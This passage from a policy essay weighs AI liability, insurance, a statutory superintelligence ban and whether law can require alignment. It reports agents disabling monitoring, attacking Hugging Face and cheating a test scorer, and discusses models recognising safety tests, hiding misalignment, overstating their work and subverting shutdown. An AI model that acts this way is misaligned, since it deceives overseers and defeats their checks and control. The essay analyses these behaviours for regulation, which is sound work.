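A court would also have to estimate the risk. Hugging Face's compensation would depend on its actual losses, but punitive damages would depend on how likely such an attack was to turn into a catastrophe. If one expert put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the punitive award would be $1 billion or $1 million, depending on which expert the court believed. Weil acknowledges that researchers still need to develop methods for these estimates. Legislators would probably have to change the law too, since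 US law greatly limits punitive damages, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal.

Developers might respond by eliminating small, visible failures without making a catastrophe less likely, as Weil concedes in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would tie damages closely to how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk, but the court would then have another difficult number to estimate.

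Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though it did not fund the research. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. They are racing for a market they think will shape humanity's future, and founders tend to be overconfident. If he is right, making developers pay more would change their behaviour less than one would expect from the arithmetic. But $20 billion is only a fiftieth of the damage in the example, so his thought experiment is weak evidence about the largest disasters.

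### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act. Compensation for the public now comes from two layers, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

- Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A possible 5% surcharge brings the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion.

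The Act caps the industry's liability for an accident at that total, and Congress would decide whether to pay victims anything more. In return, owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Owners would pay into the second layer only after an accident. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait almost seven years for the full amount.

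No accident has yet exhausted the first layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses straight away, without waiting for a court ruling.

Critics call the cap a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion without a guaranteed source. Supporters reply that the cap gives victims a secure fund and quicker payment. Both sides are right. The cap is a subsidy because it relieves owners of part of the cost of the worst accidents, even though taxpayers have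 not yet had to pay for it. But a small utility would go bankrupt long before paying $16 billion, so its victims may receive more from the pool than from an uncapped lawsuit.

For AI, the cap would make the incentive problem worse. With liability limited to $16.3 billion, the company in the earlier example would face an expected cost of $16.3 million instead of $100 million, even if it had to pay the whole amount itself. Weil rejects a cap for this reason, arguing that one makes sense only if the purpose of liability is compensation and not prevention. The pool would also be much smaller than the nuclear fund. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million, and each would need to commit about $3 billion to match the nuclear fund.

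### Compulsory insurance for AI

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice of a talk he gave in February. Insurance turns the risk of a remote disaster into a yearly premium. An insurer can inspect a developer, charge it less for better safeguards, or refuse to cover it. However, an insured company has less of its own money at stake and so less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. The insurer has to be strict enough to make up for this.

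Trout thinks an insurance requirement could achieve that if it covered only the few developers at the frontier and only catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. He would bar developers from using an insurer they own, because it would have little reason to overrule its parent. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the limit. A single-reactor nuclear site pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or about 0.2%.

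Trout expects private insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry run a joint pool if they didn't. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, so they would want to know how careful the others were. Under a negligence rule, however, a single insurer could also save money by keeping the industry's standards low, since courts often judge care by what the industry does. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which low standards would not reduce what the insurer pays.

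### What insurers sell and exclude

Insurers are instead moving away from covering AI. In 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American were among the insurers that sought regulators' permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, as *The coverage gap* reports, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026), an opinion article in the trade press, says state regulators have approved over 80% of exclusion requests.

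These exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. For frontier developers, the problem is that the available policies are far too small. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a fortieth of Trout's minimum. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They can't price the risk that a fault in a widely used model leads to thousands of claims at once, because insurance depends on most customers not having an accident at the same time.

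Some insurers already examine AI systems. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before covering it and declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Such testing is useful for common errors, which produce enough claims for an insurer to learn from, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes.

### Liability in the current bills

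Most recent federal proposals would preserve or extend liability, though none has become law. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI (McCarty, *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would go further by allowing claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. An injured person would not have to show that a better design existed if the one used was "manifestly unreasonable", which would remove one of the main obstacles in product cases. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) adds that developers could not use contracts to avoid these claims, and that states could keep stronger protections.

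After the summer's attacks, senators from both parties also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The FRONTIER Act leaves developers open to lawsuits but protects the verifiers who assess them.

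Federal preemption could undo some of what these bills provide. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Tort law is mostly state law, so a broad preemption clause could abolish ordinary negligence claims and leave victims with whatever the federal duty provided. A clause that displaced only state AI statutes would leave those claims intact.

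### Combining liability with rules

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the core problem. Liability would still be useful after regulation arrived, because a rule gives a company no reason to do more than it requires. Suppose a federal standard demands outside testing for any model that scores above 60 on a weapons test, and a developer has private reasons to think its model's score of 58 is too low. The standard doesn't require outside testing, but a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to test anyway. Legislators would remove that reason if they made compliance with the standard a complete defence in court.

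Rules would also make lawsuits easier to win. Negligence cases now lack a settled measure of care. A federal standard would give judges one, and incident reports and audits would give claimants evidence. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards can already help a court decide what care was reasonable.

For catastrophes that no company could pay for, safeguards have to work beforehand. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, the government may need to approve models before release, as it does with new medicines.

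## The case for a statutory ban

Requiring federal approval for models, as for medicines, only works if someone can judge whether a model is safe enough. Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone can judge this for superintelligence, an AI system more capable than people at most intellectual work. They therefore want legislators to ban it.

### The argument

A superintelligence might act against people's wishes, and people might be unable to stop it because it would outthink them. If nobody can show beforehand that such a system would stay under control, a company that builds one is guessing, and so is a regulator or verifier that approves it, however honest its staff are. An insurer can't compensate anyone after a disaster that kills everyone. With most technologies, people can correct their mistakes after seeing what happens, but a loss of control over a superintelligence might leave nobody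 able to correct anything. On this view, nobody should have the authority to take that risk.

Supporters want the legislature to impose the ban because the people exposed to the risk elect its members, and because a statute is harder to withdraw than a promise. Sen. Bernie Sanders points out in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they would halt development they could not make safe. A ban would require them to do so even if a competitor continued.

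This argument can hold even if disaster is unlikely, but only if nobody can demonstrate control in advance and a ban would lower the risk. Most of the objections concern whether a ban would lower the risk.

### Who wants a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, made an early case for a ban in *TIME* magazine. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for international agreements to stop large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for tracking all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

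Yudkowsky returned to enforcement in April 2026, after someone attacked Sam Altman's home with a firebomb. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues for predictable punishment by states and against violence by individuals, which he considers a worse way to achieve political goals. He also defends the right to warn loudly about extinction, even though an unstable person might hear the warning. He says he wants to save everyone, including Altman. One reader suggested condensing the essay to the claim that only global control of GPUs would be enough.

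Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal authorisation to develop these models and approval to deploy them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

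The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. An early September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a test that products already on sale could arguably meet. The bill as introduced covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The newer wording is narrower, but someone still has to decide what counts as a domain and whether to compare systems with an average adult or the best expert in each field.

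Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The same article describes the bill as unlikely to pass, and it was still in committee in early November. It still has support in Congress, though. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari says a pause and a ban can't wait until 2027.

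Irreplaceable, a campaign group that began work in August 2026, wants to build public pressure for a halt. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with partners including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Women's March. In *Our Plan*, the group aims for federal legislation in 2029 and binding rules by January 2030, including a "legal wall" against AI that endangers humanity, but doesn't specify which systems the wall would keep out. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile report, says the group discloses no donors, pays organisers $2,000 a week and has ties to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. This weakens the group's claim to be a purely popular movement, but doesn't affect whether a halt is wise.

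### Drawing a line that inspectors can see

Nobody can test whether a system exceeds human ability until somebody has built it. Officials enforcing a ban on superintelligence therefore need an earlier sign if they are to stop a developer in time.

The usual candidate is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley that would set up a federal evaluation programme, uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute is easy to define, and a company knows roughly how much it will need before it starts training.

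Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less training compute. Suppose that improved methods halve the compute needed each year. After four years, a developer could stay under a ceiling of 10^26 operations and train a model as capable as one that takes 1.6 × 10^27 operations today. Legislators could lower the ceiling to keep pace, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but after ten years it would stand at about 10^23 and would affect many universities and small firms. A ceiling on training compute also wouldn't stop developers from making a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

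Officials could count chips instead. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 32,000 chips for three months. If the law required registration of every cluster above 1,000 chips, an unregistered cluster would need about eight years to finish the same run. This gives inspectors a large margin, but if algorithms became ten times more efficient, the run would take less than ten months. A chip register also can't show whether a cluster is training a forbidden model or serving customers, so inspectors would need access to the site and its records. Chips sold before the register began would be hard to find.

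The third kind of line prohibits specific activities. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration from the coalition campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would forbid designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without people, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These capabilities are closer to the actual danger than a count of operations, but they are harder to observe and define. For example, engineers already use AI to write training code, and it isn't obvious how much human review would keep this from counting as self-improvement.

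A workable ban would probably combine all three. Chip records would show inspectors where to look, a compute ceiling would catch most large runs, and the list of activities would apply to smaller ones. Even so, a developer with a good enough algorithm and a modest cluster could evade detection.

### Development abroad and in secret

An American statute can't stop work in China. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article, recounts that when a reporter asked President Trump in September whether AI should slow down, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins". The article also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who answers such thinking by calling this kind of race a "suicide race". If nobody can control a superintelligence, it doesn't matter much which country builds it first. But this argument only persuades a government that believes nobody can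 control one. If Chinese leaders thought they could, they would see an American ban as an opportunity.

For that reason, nearly every serious proposal for a ban includes an international agreement. Sanders and Casar would make such agreements US policy and support them with export controls. An earlier Sanders bill, published by the U.S. Senate (2026) in March, would halt new data centre construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. It would also stop exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Export controls give other countries a reason to join while they depend on American technology, but also a reason to make their own chips.

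Secret development under a treaty would be difficult at first. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that a working GPU cluster is in some ways harder to hide than a nuclear weapon, because it needs electricity, and that chip factories are conspicuous too. Employees can also report an illegal project. The electricity argument holds for training at today's scale, since a cluster of 32,000 chips draws tens of megawatts, but it weakens as developers find ways to train with fewer chips.

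Some of the necessary tools don't exist yet. Over 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* calls this a request for a "pause button" and considers it inadequate, because it advocates stopping the replacement of human labour altogether, even by AI that works as intended. That goal would justify a much wider ban than the danger of losing control of AI does.

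### Lost benefits and state power

A halt would also delay whatever good a superintelligence could do. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if a superintelligence would immediately prevent all those deaths, a delay of up to 13 years would lead to fewer expected deaths than going ahead, provided the delay removed the risk entirely. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 1,000, the longest worthwhile delay would be about seven weeks. People who disagree about a ban may therefore disagree only about the size of the danger, and Hinton's figure, like Amodei's, is a personal judgment.

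The ban would also leave most current AI in place. Tom's Guide notes that the Sanders bill would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots, so their users would mostly miss out on future improvements.

Enforcement would give the state great power. The new department could order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a system, and companies could forfeit intellectual property and assets. A Russian reader of Yudkowsky's essay objects that law isn't predictable everywhere, and says Russian statutes are so broad that everybody breaks one, which lets officials punish whomever they choose. The September summary's definition posed some of this danger, because a prosecutor might have applied it to almost any leading developer. A narrower definition and the requirement of recklessness both help reduce the danger.

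A separate problem is that the state might not restrain itself. If the armed forces could continue developing AI in secret, the public would still bear the risk, and the government would gain a monopoly. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal would have banned military development too. Sanders's proposal would bind every "person or entity", but his announcements don't mention the military.

### Whether a ban could make AI more dangerous

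Some opponents argue that restrictions would increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people or resist shutdown to study how this happens and how to prevent it. The proposal Sanders announced in September would ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", which, read literally, would outlaw these experiments. The department could license such work in isolated laboratories. The absence of stronger models would be harder to make up for, since a safeguard that works on today's systems may fail on their successors. But researchers would have more time, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face suggests that current models already misbehave enough to be worth studying.

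If factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving algorithms during a temporary pause, developers could train a far more capable model on the day the pause ended, without the experience they would have gained from smaller steps. A limit on chips or data centres would reduce this jump. Careless developers would also catch up if only careful ones obeyed the law. These objections are serious for a short pause in one country, but less so for a long halt that covers chips and includes the main AI powers.

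### The US Constitution

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, studied how American courts might treat two measures milder than a ban: federal approval of models and secrecy for AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so the authors are sympathetic to restrictions.

The First Amendment protects speech, and Mark and Scher think it probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. In the 1990s, the mathematician Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A district court found that software could be speech. Mark and Scher read the appeals court's decision as excluding object code, the form that instructs a machine and that people don't normally read. The case isn't binding precedent, so the question remains open.

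Even if the First Amendment applies, they expect courts to allow a requirement that developers get approval before release, as long as the procedure is fair. A ban on publishing research would face a much harder test. Courts presume that such a restraint is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A paper that makes training 10% more efficient would hardly meet that standard, so Congress would find this kind of research the hardest to suppress, even though it does the most to undermine a ban. A series of such papers would eventually defeat a compute ceiling.

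Nuclear law offers a partial precedent. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposes sending the Energy Department a model that can produce such information, hoping officials would declare the whole model a state secret. But secrecy would not stop the government from developing the model further.

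Limits on delegating power to agencies are a smaller obstacle for a ban than for most regulation. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. If Congress writes the prohibition into the statute, it has made that decision itself. But the Sanders bill would leave the safety rules to the new department, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

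They consider due process a negligible problem for an approval scheme if the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and when. It becomes a bigger problem if the law imposes prison sentences, because courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids. A ban on exceeding 10^26 operations would almost certainly survive such a challenge, but a ban on exceeding human ability "across most domains" might not, even though it fits the danger better.

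### When a ban would end

Even a "permanent" ban lasts only until Congress repeals it. A conditional ban ends when somebody finds that its condition is met.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Repeal | Congress |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Development of the most advanced models | A working regulator with safety rules and a review process | Presumably the new department |
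| Sanders's data-centre bill | New data centres | An AI safety law | Congress |
| Stop the Race to Replace Humans' declaration | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Nobody named |

Only the declaration makes the end of the ban depend on evidence that superintelligence itself would be safe. It doesn't name anyone to judge that evidence, and each candidate has a weakness. Developers have a stake in the answer, and so do many of the scientists who know the subject best. A federal department could appoint independent experts, but a president could replace its head with someone who favoured a particular finding. Public support is also hard to certify without a vote.

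Under Hawley's bill, according to Congress Docket, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved. A conditional ban could divide the work in a similar way, lifting only if an independent scientific panel found the proof sufficient and Congress accepted the remaining risk. Legislators could then keep the ban in place by doing nothing, and if no proof could satisfy the panel, the conditional ban would be permanent too.

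## Can a statute require an AI system to be aligned?

If a ban is to end when somebody proves that superintelligence is controllable, officials need a way to recognise the proof. They need the same ability to enforce a milder law that tells developers to build aligned systems. Congress could easily write that requirement, but it is enforceable only if a court or an inspector can tell whether a developer has complied. Speed limits work because drivers and police can both measure a car's speed, but nobody has a comparable way to measure alignment.

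A statute would also have to specify what the developer must do about the model, rather than impose the duty on the model itself. AI systems currently have no legal duties, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), and fining a model would achieve nothing.

### One requirement written as five duties

One part of alignment is that the model must not deceive its developer. This matters because a developer that can't trust its model's reports can't rely on many of its other checks. A legislature could turn this requirement into any of five kinds of duty.

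| Kind of duty | What the statute might say | What would prove a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The model must not deceive its developer | An instance of deception, with evidence that it was not a mistake | The developer holds the evidence and can't guarantee the outcome |
| Measured performance | In a specified test, the model must deceive the testers in no more than 1 of 1,000 trials | A failed repeat of the test | The model may behave differently outside the test |
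| Prescribed method | The developer must check the model's activity logs every day with a separate monitoring system | Gaps in the record of checks | The method may stop working |
| Plan | The developer must write, publish and follow a plan for preventing and detecting deception | A difference between the plan and the company's records | The plan may be weak |
| Approval | Nobody may use the model until a named official has approved the evidence on deception | A model in use without an approval | The official may be wrong |

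The outcome duty looks the strictest but is the hardest to enforce. Suppose a model's report lists 50 safety checks when the model ran only 40. The model may have deceived its developer, or it may have made a mistake, since models often produce false statements by accident. A court could ask whether a human author intended to mislead, but Kolt and colleagues warn that intent may not be the right concept for an AI system. Investigators could read the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked, and they could repeat the task many times. If the model overstated its work in 60 of 100 runs when the truth would have lost it a reward, and in 5 of 100 runs when it wouldn't, accidental error would be a poor explanation. But the developer is best placed to run that experiment, and the result might expose the developer to a penalty.

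An outcome duty would also punish developers for failures they don't yet know how to prevent. A legislature could soften it by requiring only reasonable care. A court would then have to decide which tests and safeguards a careful developer uses, so the duty would govern methods or plans instead of outcomes.

A prescribed method is much easier to inspect, but it can become useless without anyone breaking the law. OpenAI's agents were able to disable monitoring, so a developer could run the required check every day and learn nothing from it.

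The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on a safety framework that a large developer must publish and follow. Under the text before the US House of Representatives, the framework must explain how the developer reviews its test results before deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. If the developer's records showed that it had skipped this review, the government could prove a breach without knowing anything about the model.

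Breaches of an approval rule are the easiest to prove. Senator Hawley's bill for a federal evaluation programme comes close to such a rule. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would forbid developers to deploy a model or publish it for download unless they were taking part in government testing. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. To prove a breach, an inspector would only have to show that the model was available and that the developer had refused to hand over code, training data or anything else the testers requested. Neither fact would show whether the model is honest, and a developer can take part in testing without its model passing.

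### Aims and means

The duties that are easiest to enforce therefore tend to provide the least information about the model. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) describe a general mismatch between the goals of AI regulations and what they make people do. They ask whether anyone can comply with a proposal, and whether compliance would reduce the harm at a feasible cost. An outcome duty on deception is hard to comply with, because no developer can promise that its model will never deceive the developer itself. Any developer can comply with an approval rule by waiting for an official's signature, but the signature reduces harm only if the official has good evidence.

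One example from Guha and colleagues is the proposal to make companies put a hidden digital signature in AI-generated text. Experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably, so a law requiring it might produce little more than paperwork. They also point out that regulatory aims can conflict. For instance, a duty to monitor models closely for deception could require a company to read its customers' private conversations.

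Khan finds a similar problem in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. The proposal would require risk evaluations, outside audits and comparable transparency reports, which all rely on methods that don't exist yet. These obligations can't mean much until somebody develops those methods. If Congress enacted all of the obligations at once, the first audits would probably cover whatever the auditors already knew how to check.

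### What clean test results can prove

Of the five duties, only a required performance level would let an inspector directly check the model's behaviour before release. How much the inspector could prove this way depends partly on arithmetic.

Suppose a model deceives its developer with the same probability *p* on every task, and the result of one task doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing no deception in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. At the 95% confidence level, this is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

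(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

An inspector who sees 3,000 clean trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model deceives in no more than about 1 task in 1,000. The inspector would need three billion clean trials to support a rate of one in a billion, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. At a minute each, these would take one copy of the model about 5,700 years, or 10,000 copies about seven months. This is conceivable for short tasks but not for projects that take days. If the model deceives once in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the inspector needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

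Even one deception per 1,000 tasks may be a poor result for a popular product. At that rate, a model that handled ten million tasks a day would deceive people 10,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the examiners notice every deception. If they notice only half, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a rate of 1 in 500. And the trials have to resemble the model's later work, which is hard to arrange when small differences matter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time when the form of the request changed slightly. A test that put each request in only one form would not detect this.

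### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic is invalid if the model behaves well only during tests. Kolt and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Needham and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues, as evidence that AI systems recognise safety tests, and other research in which systems sometimes concealed their misalignment. Developers have since released much more capable models, which are probably better at recognising tests.

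A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the experimental evidence that models might deceive their developers as preliminary, and says researchers disagree about whether it predicts behaviour in ordinary use. The attack on Hugging Face has since added evidence from outside such experiments, because many of the agents were trying to trick the test's scorer. They were cheating to score well at hacking, not pretending to be harmless, but a model that can do one could presumably learn to do the other.

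An inspection can still catch a deceptive model that recognises most tests, but it will probably fail if the model recognises nearly all of them. Suppose a model deceives in 1 of every 100 tasks it believes are real work, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, only 30 of the inspector's 3,000 trials can reveal deception. The chance that all 30 are clean is 74%, so the inspector would probably certify a rate of 1 in 1,000 when the true rate was ten times higher. If the model recognises 90% of tests, 300 trials can reveal deception, and the chance that all of them are clean falls to about 5%.

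A law that set a performance level should therefore require some tests that are very hard for a model to distinguish from real work. Developers could build them from records of past tasks. But an inspector can't directly observe which tests a model has recognised as tests, and would have to estimate their share from other experiments.

### Crash tests and causal theories

Some researchers think regulators couldn't rely on such tests even if models never recognised that they were being tested. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety test can support regulation only if a causal theory connects its result to later performance. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, physics gives us reason to expect it to protect them at 30 km/h, because a slower crash involves less force. Drug regulators also use theories, such as how body weight affects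 the right dose, to choose which patients to include in a trial.

They find no such theory for deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its data well, and the model can use any pattern that helps. Researchers have found models that answered yes to every question containing the words "Do you see a", and others that labelled all sports pictures as tennis. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy with a short list of requests, where all the dangerous ones contain the word "help". A toy that refuses any request with that word passes the test perfectly, but may still answer a child who asks it to "provide instructions for building a bomb".

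A longer list would remove that flaw, but the regulator still wouldn't know which other patterns the toy had learned. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may also fit it to the test without making it safer. Mathematical proof isn't a realistic alternative, because even proving that a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that the law should require human oversight wherever a malfunction would be too dangerous, and warning labels elsewhere.

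They are right that tests can't guarantee safety, but they underrate how much evidence tests can provide. As they concede, approved drugs sometimes have side effects that nobody can explain. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, a trial is informative, largely because its patients resemble the people who will take the drug. Similarly, an inspector could test a model on a random sample of real tasks to learn something about its failure rate on other tasks of the same kind.

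Their argument was about malfunctions rather than misaligned goals, but it is stronger when applied to deception. A drug has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Nobody has a theory of how the model produces its behaviour, which is what would help a regulator with this problem.

### Certifying a failure rate

Gadi Perl, who worked on *Beyond Benchmarks*, took a more hopeful view a year later. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of conditions in which the system must stay within that rate. A statistical test can then show whether the system does so, without the tester needing to see inside it.

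To apply their method to images, for example, a tester takes a picture that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Researchers have compared the method with exact counts on small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. The estimates came within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact counts took hours.

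Levy and Perl apply the idea to a car's emergency braking system, which has to detect pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. This is a proof of concept and not a test of a real car. They set the limit at one failure in a billion and calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that makes few assumptions. They point out that developers can work out the necessary sample in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula gives

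*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10^-9)^2) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 pictures.

At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. The simpler calculation for clean trials would require about 4.6 billion pictures, still a lot but not absurd. Their approach is therefore more practical for a limit of one in a thousand than for the limit they chose.

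The certificate is also a poor fit for frontier models. When testers make small random changes to text, a language model's scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applies. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose model. Failures are also harder to judge than in image recognition, because examiners can agree on whether a picture contains a pedestrian but may disagree about whether a misleading answer was deception.

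The more useful part of the proposal for frontier AI is the order of decisions. Levy and Perl find that no major regulatory framework gives a number for acceptable risk. Under their scheme, an authority must publicly state one before anyone can run the test, so a developer couldn't choose the limit after seeing its own results.

### A duty to report deception

Congress could require developers to report deception when it happens instead of setting a limit on it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced does this. The Act treats a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident. As in the state laws, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

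The exception for tests is sensible, because researchers provoke deception to study it and would otherwise have to report every successful experiment. Its scope is less clear. OpenAI designed its July test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive the company, so deception during that test might still have to be reported. The AI Kill Switch Act has a much wider exception. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the act would exclude events in structured testing and cover only systems that a company offers to others. The bill would therefore probably not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it.

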